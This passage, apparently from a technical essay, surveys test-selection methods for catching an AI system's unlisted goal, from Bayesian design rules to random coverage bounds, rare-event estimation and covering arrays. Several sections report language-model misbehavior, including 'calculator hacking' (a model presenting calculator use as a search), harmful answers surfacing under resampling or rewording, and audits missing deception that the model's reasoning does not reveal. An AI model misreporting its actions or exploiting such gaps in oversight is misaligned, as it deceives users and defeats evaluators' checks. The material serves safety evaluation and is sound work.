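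Many rules for choosing tests can't give any value to a test where every candidate hypothesis predicts the same behavior. No result of such a test changes the candidates' weights, so a rule that scores tests by how far the weights move gives it zero, however the rule averages over the possible results.

### Rules that guard against misleading results

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the choice of a test as a game against an adversary. The investigator has a model $p$ of how goals and behavior are related. The adversary may replace it with any other model $q$ whose average KL divergence from $p$ stays within a budget $\rho$. The investigator then looks for tests that remain informative under the worst permitted $q$, where the information from test $x$ is

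$$U(x,q) = D\big(q(G,Y \mid x) \,\|\, p(G)\,q(Y \mid x)\big)$$

This is a divergence, so it can't be negative. The adversary can also leave the investigator's model unchanged, since that uses none of the budget. In the agreement region, goal and behavior are independent under that model, so $U(x,p) = 0$ and the worst case is zero.

The solution that Abdulsamad and colleagues derive gives the same answer. For a finite list of candidates, it becomes

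$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1} \log_2 \sum_y \Big(\sum_i w_i P_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the investigator trusts the model less. If every $P_i$ equals the pooled prediction $\bar P$, the expression in large brackets is $\bar P^{\alpha}$, the sum over behaviors is 1, and the logarithm is zero.

The pessimistic rule favors tests that would be informative even if the model were somewhat wrong. It gives the investigator no reason to run tests that would be informative only if the model were wrong, which are the ones needed to find an unlisted goal. Making the rule more pessimistic by moving $\alpha$ toward zero doesn't help either, since the value of every test then falls to zero, as Abdulsamad and colleagues show.

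Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change how results affect the weights. They replace the probability that a candidate gave to a result with a loss $\ell_i(x,y)$, which is larger the worse the candidate's prediction fits:

$$w_i' \propto w_i \, e^{-\omega \ell_i(x,y)}$$

The number $\omega$ controls how strongly a result counts. With $\omega = 1$ and $\ell_i = -\ln P_i(y \mid x)$, this is Bayes' rule. The *Gibbs expected information gain* is the KL divergence of the new weights from the old, averaged over results, with less influence given to those that look contaminated. If the loss depends on a candidate's prediction, as it does for all the losses studied, then when all candidates make the same prediction they have the same loss, so their weights don't change and the Gibbs gain is zero.

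The table below compares the three rules for the maze with a 5% slip rate and two equally weighted candidates. The Gibbs row uses the same logarithmic loss as Bayes' rule.

| Rule | First disagreement test (bits) | Any test in the agreement region (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.71 | 0 |
| Maximin rule, $\alpha = 1/2$ | 0.48 | 0 |
| Gibbs gain, $\omega = 1/2$ | 0.31 | 0 |

Under both new rules, the investigator concludes less from a disagreement test. With $\omega = 1/2$, one trip to the cheese raises the weight on "go to the cheese" to 0.81 instead of 0.95. The investigator stays uncertain for longer and so has a reason to run more disagreement tests, but still has no reason to run tests where all the hypotheses agree.

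The Gibbs rule does well at what it was designed for. Barlas and colleagues simulated a search for two objects that emit signals, with some of the readings corrupted. Ordinary information gain explored poorly and failed to find the pair, but the Gibbs rule found both. It also tended to do better in their other problems when 30% to 50% of the results were corrupted. However, they chose to study corrupted data and wrong assumptions about noise rather than models with the wrong structure, and a model that is missing a goal has the wrong structure.

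This kind of robustness could even make an unlisted goal harder to notice. One of their losses gives less weight to any observation far from what the model predicts, on the assumption that it is probably an outlier. An investigator who treated the mouse's behavior the same way would give the least weight to seeing the mouse walk out of the maze with the cheese.

### Looking for signs that the whole list is wrong

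A rule could instead reward tests that might show that every candidate on the list is wrong. To calculate that reward in advance, the investigator needs some idea of what would happen if they were all wrong. According to Barlas and colleagues, a 2023 method by Tommie Catanach and Niladri Das assumes that the true model belongs to a known set, and averages the information gain over data generated from that set. They describe another method, by Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, that draws the data from a flexible "designer distribution", which is supposed to be close to the truth.

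Drawing results from a better distribution isn't enough if the rule still scores them by the change in the listed candidates' weights, because that change is zero throughout the agreement region. The alternative has to enter the score itself. One simple way is to measure how far an alternative's prediction $A$ is from the pooled prediction of the list:

$$D\big(A(Y \mid x) \,\|\, \bar P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

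Suppose the investigator thinks of a mouse that carries cheese out when the cheese is near an open exit. With the cheese in the corner and the exit open, leaving has a 95% chance under this alternative and a 5% chance under the list, so the score is about 3.8 bits. With the cheese elsewhere, after three results for the cheese, the score is almost zero because the alternative and the list now predict the same thing. The rule therefore selects the test with the cheese in the corner and the exit open.

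But it does so because the investigator named the right alternative. If the alternative had been a mouse that waits beside an open exit when the cheese is elsewhere, it would have predicted the corner in the revealing situation, as the candidates did, and that situation would have scored zero. Such a rule finds failures that somebody has partly imagined. With a less specific alternative, such as a catch-all hypothesis, the investigator would need less foresight.

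### A rule that rewards representative tests

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, ask what makes a set of tests safe to learn from when the model is wrong. In their simplest experiment, the truth is a curve, $y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$, plus a little noise, but the investigator can only fit straight lines. The investigator runs ten tests, each at a chosen $x$ between −4 and 4, then uses the fitted line to predict $y$ at values of $x$ spread evenly over that range.

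Straight lines are easiest to tell apart at the ends of the range, so maximizing information gain always means testing at $x = 4$ or $x = -4$. If we ignore noise and prior assumptions, the investigator finds $y = 1$ at $x = 4$ and $y = -15$ at $x = -4$. The line $y = -7 + 2x$ passes through both points, so all ten tests seem to confirm it. But at $x = 0$, which is untested, the line predicts −7 and the true value is 1.

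The paper splits the average squared error of a fitted model into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\hat f$ the fitted model and $\bar f$ the best model in the class, with averages taken over the situations that arise in real use:

$$E[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = E[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + E[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2E[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

The first part is the error of the best available model, which no choice of tests can reduce. The second comes from settling on some other model. The third, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification or de-amplification, is positive if the two kinds of error tend to point in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel.

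In the example, the best straight line has an error of 5.7. The line through the two ends adds 28.4, for a total of 34.1, six times as much. The third part is exactly zero, as it would be for any other straight line, because the errors of the best line average to zero and aren't correlated with $x$. So in this experiment, better tests can help only by bringing the fitted line closer to the best one.

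For the mouse that carries the cheese out, "go to the cheese" is the best candidate on the list when the four test situations are equally common. The investigator has already chosen it, so the second and third parts of the error are zero and the first part accounts for all of it. Representative tests can't improve the prediction until somebody adds a candidate, but they can show the investigator that it is wrong.

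### The bound and what it assumes

Tang and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the error. Let $p(x)$ be how often situation $x$ arises in real use and $q(x)$ how often the investigator tests it. The limit depends on the largest ratio between them:

$$C = \sup_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

For a finite list $F$ and $n$ tests, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when $\hat A \ge 0$:

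$$R \le C\left(B^2 + \frac{128\,M^2 \ln(|F|/\delta)}{3n} - \sqrt{3}\,\hat A\right)$$

Here $R$ is the average squared error in real use, $B$ is the largest gap between the best candidate and the truth, and $M$ limits the size of outcomes and predictions. $\hat A$ is the average of $(\hat f - \bar f)(\bar f - f^*)$ over the situations tested. When $\hat A$ is negative, 224 replaces 128 and the last term becomes $-2\hat A$, which raises the limit.

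The proof assumes that $q(x)$ is positive everywhere, so every situation has some chance of being tested. Disagreement-driven selection violates this assumption because it gives situations in the agreement region no chance of being tested. If any of those situations arises in real use, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ may not be a usable measure when an investigator tests only part of the range that matters.

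Suppose instead that a tenth of the investigator's tests are spread evenly over the four maze situations. Each situation then gets at least 2.5% of the tests and makes up 25% of real use, so $C$ is at most 10. "Go to the cheese" could be wrong in 2.5% of tests and 25% of real use, a tenfold increase, which is the largest possible when $C$ is 10.

The limit is also very loose for small numbers of tests. With two candidates, outcomes between −1 and 1, 95% confidence and $\hat A = 0$, the middle term is about $157/n$. Squared error cannot exceed 4 on that scale, so the limit is uninformative with fewer than 40 tests. Tang and colleagues used 10 tests in two of their experiments and 30 in the third, and they list the tightness of the limit as an open question.

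The last term also needs care. In the three-part formula, a positive product of the two errors increases the total, but a positive $\hat A$ lowers the upper limit on the error. Tang and colleagues explain this by saying that testing where the two errors agree reduces the part of the error that tests can reduce. That may be so, but lowering the limit does not necessarily lower the error itself.

### What the new rule does in the agreement region

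Tang and colleagues propose a rule called R-I, for "representative and informative". It compares the situations tested so far, $h$, with those that arise in real use, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is small when two collections are alike:

$$\text{R-I}(x) = \mathrm{EIG}(x)\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(h \cup \{x\},\, p)}{\mathrm{MMD}(h,\, p)}\right)$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more the rule favors tests that make the whole set more representative. A second rule, R-IDeA, multiplies this by another factor between 0 and 1, intended to favor de-amplifying tests.

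Both rules multiply the information gain, so a test in the agreement region still scores zero, no matter how much more representative it would make the set. With $\lambda = 1$, however, the factor in brackets is negative for any test that makes the set less representative, so a disagreement test can score below zero and rank below an agreement test.

This happens quickly in the maze if the four situations are equally common and equally unlike one another. The investigator first runs a test with the cheese outside the corner and the exit shut, then the same test with the exit open. Repeating either test would make the set more lopsided, so a repeat has a negative value, about −0.001 bits. The two tests with the cheese in the corner are each worth zero, so they now rank first. An investigator who breaks ties at random has an even chance of choosing the one that reveals the unlisted goal.

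With $\lambda = 0.5$, the factor stays positive, and the third and all later tests are also disagreement tests. So the rule can reach the agreement region only when $\lambda$ is high enough to make every informative test look harmful. Even then, it doesn't distinguish the untested situation from the one in which the mouse was trained.

Adding the two considerations would be more reliable than multiplying them. If the value of a test were its information gain plus $c$ times the resulting drop in MMD, then after the same two tests, any $c$ above about 0.04 would lead the investigator to test in the agreement region. The value of a test there would depend on the investigator's account of which situations arise in real use, not on the candidates. If that account includes no open exits, the rule won't select a test with one.

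### How the rule performed

The experiments compared both new rules with ordinary information gain and with tests drawn at random from situations in real use. When the model was right, all the methods ended with similar errors in the straight-line problem, and covariate shift (the mismatch between tested and real situations) did little harm. The methods' results differed when the model was wrong.

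| Problem | What was wrong with the model | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a curve | Only straight lines allowed | 10, repeated in 20 runs | R-IDeA best, then R-I; both beat random tests |
| Locating two sound sources | Assumed too weak a background signal and too strong a source | 30 | R-IDeA best, though its tests were the least representative |
| Timing blood samples after a drug dose | Assumed two absorption rates instead of one | 10 | R-IDeA best, again with the least representative tests |

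These results depend on the settings. With $\lambda = 1$, R-IDeA did worse than random tests at locating the sources. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it did worse than random tests in the drug problem, and both new rules did worse than random tests in a harder version of the curve problem. An investigator who doesn't know how the model is wrong can't easily tell which setting to use, and Tang and colleagues leave that choice to future work.

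In two of the three problems, the best rule chose the least representative tests, so representativeness can't explain its success there. Tang and colleagues credit de-amplification, but their argument for how to find de-amplifying tests has a gap. They claim that the product of the two errors is large wherever the current prediction is far enough from the best candidate's, but the product can be negative there. If the truth is 0, the best candidate predicts 1 and the current prediction is −10, the distance is 11 but the product is −11.

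Barlas and colleagues, two of whom helped devise R-IDeA, later tested it at its recommended settings with corrupted data and wrong noise assumptions. In their version of the drug problem, which allowed only five blood samples, they left R-IDeA off the chart because its error was so much higher than that of the other methods. A rule that copes with one kind of wrong model may do badly with another.

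### Searching for bad outcomes

An investigator can also stop comparing candidates and look for situations in which the system does badly by the intended goal. This needs no list of wrong goals. A low score alone would be a poor guide, because a maze with the cheese walled off gives every mouse a score of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use *regret*, the gap between the best achievable result and the one the policy gets:

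$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

If nobody can reach the cheese, the best achievable result is also zero, and so is the regret.

Their paper is about training, and its two theorems compare what different training objectives allow. Ordinary training maximizes the average result over some distribution of mazes. Suppose a share $a$ of the mazes distinguishes the cheese from the corner, and a corner-seeking mouse loses at most $L$ in each. Its average result is then within $aL$ of the best possible. No real training procedure finds the exact optimum, so if training stops within $\varepsilon$ of it and $aL \le \varepsilon$, it may produce a corner-seeking mouse. With one distinguishing maze in a thousand and $L = 1$, that mouse loses at most 0.1% of a full reward on average.

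*Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret in any maze is as small as possible. If $r^*$ is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\theta) \le r^* + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The share $a$ has dropped out, so it doesn't matter how rare the distinguishing mazes are. If some policy does well in every maze, $r^*$ is zero, and training can't end with a corner-seeker that loses more than $\varepsilon$ anywhere. The guarantee is weaker when $r^*$ is large, for example when the mouse can't see the cheese, so no single policy can do well in all the mazes.

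In practice, an adversary looks for mazes where the current policy has high regret and trains the policy on those. If distinguishing mazes rise from one in a thousand to half of the training set, the average loss from pursuing the corner can rise from 0.1% to 50% of a full reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this method with training on randomly drawn mazes, which produced policies that pursued the proxy goal. The regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't find a minimax regret policy in every case. The theorem covers only policies that come close to that optimum, so it gives no guarantee for those that fell short.

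A tester can use the search without the training by keeping the system fixed and looking for the situation where its regret is highest. This search ignores whether the candidates agree, so it can select the untested corner of the maze as readily as anywhere else. A mouse that abandoned the cheese there to leave through the open exit would have high regret, and the test would expose it.

Choosing tests by regret might miss the mouse that carries the cheese out. If the reward is for reaching the cheese, this mouse earns all of it before it leaves, so its regret is zero. To catch this behavior, the tester would have to score what happens next, which requires either anticipating it or having a scoring rule that works sensibly for unfamiliar outcomes. Designers often lack such a rule, as with Alice, whose reward for reaching the gold didn't account for lava. Calculating regret also requires knowing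 the best achievable result, which is easy to compute in a small maze but has to be estimated almost everywhere else.

The tester also can't use regret to choose situations in advance, as they can with expected information gain, because nobody knows the system's regret in a situation before running it there or in a similar situation. Suppose the bad behavior appears only when ten two-way settings all have particular values. If regret rises a little with each setting that matches, the tester can change the settings one at a time, keep the changes that raise regret, and find the bad behavior in 11 runs. If regret is zero until all ten match, the first 11 runs will probably all have zero regret, and even a search that never repeats a combination will need about 512 runs on average.

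## How much protection do randomly drawn tests give?

When regret doesn't indicate which situations to test, the investigator may as well choose some at random. The simplest coverage requirement reserves part of the test budget for situations drawn at random from a stated distribution, whatever the candidates predict about them. In Dubova and colleagues' simulations, the scientists who chose at random developed the most accurate theories of their world. Random choice also provides a guarantee that anyone can calculate.

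### The chance of missing a region

Suppose the situations in which an unlisted goal would show itself make up a share $p$ of the distribution. One draw misses them with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent draws all miss them with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

To keep this below some small $\delta$, the investigator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the number of tests needed is about $3/p$. Sampling a region at least once takes 299 tests if it makes up 1% of the distribution and 29,956 if it makes up 0.01%. In the four-situation maze, the revealing situation is a quarter of the distribution, so 11 random tests are enough. If the revealing situation requires ten two-way settings to all have particular values, 3,067 tests are needed.

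The candidates don't appear in the formula, so it holds for goals that nobody has thought of.

Medical researchers use the same calculation in reverse. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of $n$ patients in a trial has a particular side effect, and $n$ is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about $3/n$. This is the *rule of three*. After 1,000 random tests without a departure from the predictions, the limit is about 0.3%, because the tests would probably have hit a larger region. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$.

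Clean tests provide little evidence about regions much smaller than $3/n$. If the region is one situation in 100,000, there is still a 99% chance that 1,000 tests will all be clean, so a clean run is little evidence that the region doesn't exist. The count also starts again if the developers retrain the system, since the earlier tests were of a different system.

A system may also deviate in only a share $s$ of its runs in the revealing situations. Each random test then has a probability $ps$ of showing the deviation, and the chance that $n$ tests all miss it is $(1-ps)^n$. If $p$ is 1% and $s$ is 10%, the number of tests needed rises from 299 to 2,995.

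For a fixed number of runs, drawing a new situation each time is always at least as good as repeating situations. In this example, running 3,000 situations once each would miss the deviation 5% of the time, while running 300 situations ten times each would miss it 14% of the time. Repeating makes sense mainly when setting up a new situation takes much more work than rerunning an old one.

Small values of $s$ seem to be common in language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always output the most probable next piece of text. When it instead generated 10,000 answers per request, drawing each piece of text at random according to its own probabilities, it gave at least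 one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

### Dividing a budget of 1,000 tests

Suppose the investigator can afford 1,000 tests and reserves 0%, 10% or 30% of them for random draws.

| Share reserved | Discriminating tests given up | Discriminating tests left | Smallest region found with 95% confidence | The same, if the system deviates in 10% of runs there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | None | None |
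| 10% | 100 | 900 | 3.0% | 30% |
| 30% | 300 | 700 | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The first hundred random tests make the biggest difference, since without them there is no guarantee. Using the entire budget for random tests would only bring the smallest region down to 0.3%.

Giving up some discriminating tests often loses little information. In the two-candidate maze, after three results favoring the cheese, another test on which the candidates disagreed provided only 0.0006 bits. Even with 1,000 equally likely candidates, the investigator needs about 10 bits to single one out. A test with two outcomes and a 5% slip rate supplies up to 0.71 bits, so about 14 perfectly chosen tests would be enough. Real candidates won't divide so neatly, but 700 tests leave plenty of room for that.

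The table also overstates the loss, because some random tests fall in the disagreement region, as half of them would in the four-situation maze. The loss matters more when the investigator wants to measure something precisely, such as how often a network like Mini and colleagues' reaches the cheese. Cutting 1,000 tests to 700 widens the margin of error by about 20%. For an investigator whose main worry is an unlisted goal, reserving 30% of the tests for random draws seems well worth the wider margin.

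### The distribution the tests come from

If the generator never produces a situation, then $p = 0$ and the tests will miss it no matter how many are run. If a situation is ten times rarer in the tests than in real use, the upper limit on how often the system deviates in real use is ten times higher. This factor of ten is the frequency ratio in Tang and colleagues' bound.

The developer of a widely used language model can avoid some of this by drawing tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does so. It takes conversations that users had with an earlier ChatGPT model, removes identifying information, cuts each one off at a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated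 audit looks for new kinds. OpenAI uses the share of replies with each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases in the GPT-5 series. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but they were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

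The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An investigator can therefore draw from the right conversations and still get the wrong answer because the test differs from real use in some other way.

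The ChatGPT sample also left out business accounts, API use and conversations with file attachments. Old conversations can't include uses that only a new model will make possible. Outside researchers have less data to draw from. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still close enough to be useful.

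### Rare situations that matter a great deal

OpenAI notes that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million simulated ones, and the formula gives a chance of about 10%. Such a failure may still happen often in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure in one message in ten million would happen about 250 times a day.

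If an investigator suspects that some rare situations matter a great deal, they can test those more often than they arise. With $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ again standing for how often situation $x$ arises in real use and in the tests, and $h(x)$ equal to 1 if the system deviates and 0 otherwise, the weighted average

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

estimates the real rate of deviation correctly on average. This is *importance sampling*, the same reweighting that Dasgupta describes for active learning, and it again needs $q$ to be positive wherever a deviation could occur. Suppose one maze in 1,000 has an open exit in real use, and the investigator opens it in half the tests. A goal that shows itself only when the exit is open becomes 500 times easier to find, and each sighting counts 1/500 toward the estimated rate. A goal that shows itself only when the exit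 is shut needs about twice as many tests as before. This is a good trade if open exits are dangerous, but somebody has to suspect exits first.

Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of harmful answers of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

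They also found that rewording a request can change the rate of harmful answers a lot. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 paraphrases, the probability was 19%. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore poor evidence about another, so a random test should vary the wording as well as the topic.

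Oversampling has a drawback for anyone looking for unlisted goals, because samples aimed at one behavior may be useless for another. Liu and colleagues avoid this by always sampling from the original model. They pause the model while it is writing many answers at once, copy the unfinished ones that seem headed toward the behavior of interest, and drop some of the others. They weight each answer so that the estimated rate of the behavior remains correct on average.

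In one experiment, researchers loosened the definition of a toxic story after they finished sampling, which made toxic stories over six times as common. Using the old samples, three versions of their method estimated the new rate to within about 2% on average, while two methods aimed at the original definition underestimated it by about 60%. An investigator who later thinks of a new goal hypothesis would want records like those from the first three.

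For a behavior with a rate of about one in 80,000, though, the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and some versions did worse. The best version's estimates were accurate when averaged over 40 runs, but the typical spread of single-run estimates was larger than the rate itself.

Targeted searches can also wrongly suggest that something never happens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating how often random inputs make a small language model produce a particular word or word fragment. The true rates, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, were known from about 4 billion random inputs. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest outputs and estimated their rate as zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The $3/n$ limit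 depends on drawing at random, so finding nothing in a targeted search doesn't justify it.

### Forecasts from near misses

A yes-or-no result discards information about how close the system came to misbehaving. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure the probability $P$ that each query produces a given behavior, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$, which rises as $P$ does. Among the highest-scoring queries, the share $S(\psi)$ with a score above $\psi$ tends to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

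$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small test set. Solving $S(\psi) = 1/n$ for $\psi$ then gives the highest score to expect among $n$ queries, where $n$ can be far larger than the test set.

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. For misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution.

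Like the search for high regret, this method works only when the behavior comes on gradually. A mouse that leaves only through an open exit provides no near misses until a draw includes an open exit. The method of Jones and colleagues, like others for estimating very low rates, also requires the behavior to be named before its probability can be measured. For an unlisted goal, the remaining option is to run ordinary random draws and have someone examine the results without knowing what to look for.

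### Recognizing a departure

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none. If the investigator notices only a share $r$ of the deviations that occur, the chance of missing the goal rises to $(1-psr)^n$. To keep $r$ high, the investigator should write down a prediction before each random test. In the agreement region, the candidate hypotheses provide this prediction, but it should also cover what the mouse does after it reaches the corner.

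The investigator also needs a rule for what counts as a departure, because with a 5% slip rate, 300 random tests will include about 15 slips. One possible rule is to rerun any surprising situation three times and count it as a departure if the mouse departs from the prediction at least twice. An ordinary slip would meet this standard 0.7% of the time, so 300 tests would produce about 0.1 false alarms. A mouse that carries the cheese out in 95% of runs would meet it 99% of the time. But a mouse that does so in only 10% of runs would meet it about 3% of the time, so the investigator would dismiss nearly every sighting of that behavior. It therefore helps to record what the mouse did each time as well, because 15 surprises in different directions are probably just slips, unlike several trips through the exit with the cheese.

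Williams and colleagues allowed for imperfect recognition when they looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 replies that GPT-5.4 gave after its release. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that the chance of missing any of them would stay below 5% if each kind occurred in at least about one reply in 35,000. If there had been only one new kind and a single sighting had been enough to catch it, the rule of three would have given about one in 233,000.

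The audit found no new kinds of misbehavior. How reassuring this is depends on whether the audit catches everything that appears ten times, and the evidence that it does is thin. Williams and colleagues report that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is only one behavior, and a relatively common one. They also say that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent. If the reasoning didn't reveal it, and each reply looked ordinary on its own, the audit could miss an unlisted goal no matter how many replies it examined.

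## What do systematic coverage requirements guarantee?

Random sampling can miss some kinds of situations. An investigator can prevent this for chosen kinds by requiring at least one test of each, even if all the candidates predict the same behavior there. Software engineers have used such rules for decades, and machine learning researchers have developed their own. Each rule guarantees that testing will reach one class of deviations, determined by what the investigator listed beforehand, but guarantees nothing about other deviations.

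### Combinations of factors

Suppose the investigator lists ten factors that might matter in the maze, each with two settings. Trying every combination would take 1,024 tests. A *covering array* of strength $t$ is a smaller set of tests in which, for any $t$ of the factors, every combination of their settings appears at least once. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the smallest possible sizes where they are known. With ten factors, 6 tests cover all pairs and 12 cover all triples.

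The survey also shows how to build the six-test array. Every factor is off in the first test. Each factor is on in three of the other five tests, with a different three for each factor. Three tests can be chosen from five in ten ways, exactly enough for ten factors.

| Test | A: exit open | B: cheese in corner | C: corner walled off | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
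| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two factors are both off in test 1. Each is on in three of the other five tests, so they must both be on in at least one of them. The two sets of three tests are different, so each factor is also on in some test where the other is off.

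The mouse carries cheese out of the maze only when the exit is open and the cheese is in the corner. Tests 2 and 3 both include this combination, even though the candidate hypotheses agree about what will happen there. The investigator only had to list the exit and the cheese's position as factors, and didn't have to suspect that they matter together.

The next table compares the cost with that of random tests in which each factor is equally likely to be on or off.

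| Factors in the combination | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests that cover them all | Random tests for a 95% chance of covering a given one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 180 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 960 | 12 | 23 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 24 | 47 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 48 to 56 | 95 |
| 6 | 13,440 | 96 to 116 | 191 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,067 |

If only one combination reveals the unlisted goal, the array is certain to reveal it with about half as many tests as random choice needs for 95% confidence. This fairly modest saving becomes much larger when the random tests come from real use and the revealing combination is rare there. If the exit is open in one maze in 1,000 and the cheese is independently in the corner in a quarter of them, random draws need about 12,000 tests for 95% confidence. The array still needs six, because its size doesn't depend on how common each setting is.

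Adding factors requires very few extra tests. The same construction covers all pairs of 1,000 factors with 14 tests, and Lawrence and colleagues note that for a fixed $t$ the size of the smallest array grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. The number of tests grows faster when each factor has more settings. If the cheese and the mouse can each start in any of 25 squares, covering that one pair of factors takes 625 tests.

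A test can contain the right pair of settings and still not show the behavior. In the six-test array, factor C is a wall that shuts off the corner, and it is on in both tests that have the exit open and the cheese in the corner. The mouse can't reach the cheese in either test, so the investigator doesn't learn what it would have done if it could. The behavior depends on three factors, since the wall must also be absent, and an array that covers all triples is certain to include that combination.

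The investigator therefore has to guess how many factors a deviation depends on. If it depends on one more factor than the array allows for, the tests may still trigger it by chance. Any four factors have 16 combinations of settings, and the 12-test array for triples includes between 8 and 12 of them. If a goal deviates only under one particular combination of four settings, the tests have roughly a 50% to 75% chance of including that combination. If the deviation requires particular settings of all ten factors, the chance falls to about 1%.

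Lawrence and colleagues cite evidence that most software errors come from interactions among a few input values. That evidence comes from programs that people wrote, where a programmer typically forgets a case involving two or three conditions. It is unclear whether trained networks behave the same way, since a network can respond to a weighted mixture of many features.

Testing a combination once may also not be enough if the system deviates in only some runs. If the mouse carries the cheese out 10% of the time, the investigator must test the combination 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and repeating the six-test array 29 times takes 174 tests. It's better to exchange the columns, or swap "on" and "off" for some factors, before each repeat. This preserves the coverage but changes the settings of the other factors, so a wall can't get in the way every time.

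### Systems with memory

A covering array treats each test as independent, but some systems remember earlier tests. Suppose the mouse carries the cheese out only on the third run in a row in which the cheese is in the corner and the exit is open. If the investigator resets the mouse's memory between runs, the mouse will behave as predicted in all 1,024 situations, so finding this goal requires testing sequences of runs without a reset.

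Engineers have a similar problem in *conformance testing*, where they check whether a device with hidden internal states matches a model of it. At each step the device receives an input, produces an output and moves to a new state. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that no finite set of tests can establish a match without some further assumption. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, a faulty device might match the model for $N$ inputs and differ from it on the next one.

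The usual assumption is that the device has at most $k$ more states than the model. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a method that then catches every fault:

1. Bring the device to each state in the model and try every input there.
2. Continue with every possible sequence of up to $k$ more inputs.
3. Finish with short sequences whose outputs tell the model's states apart.

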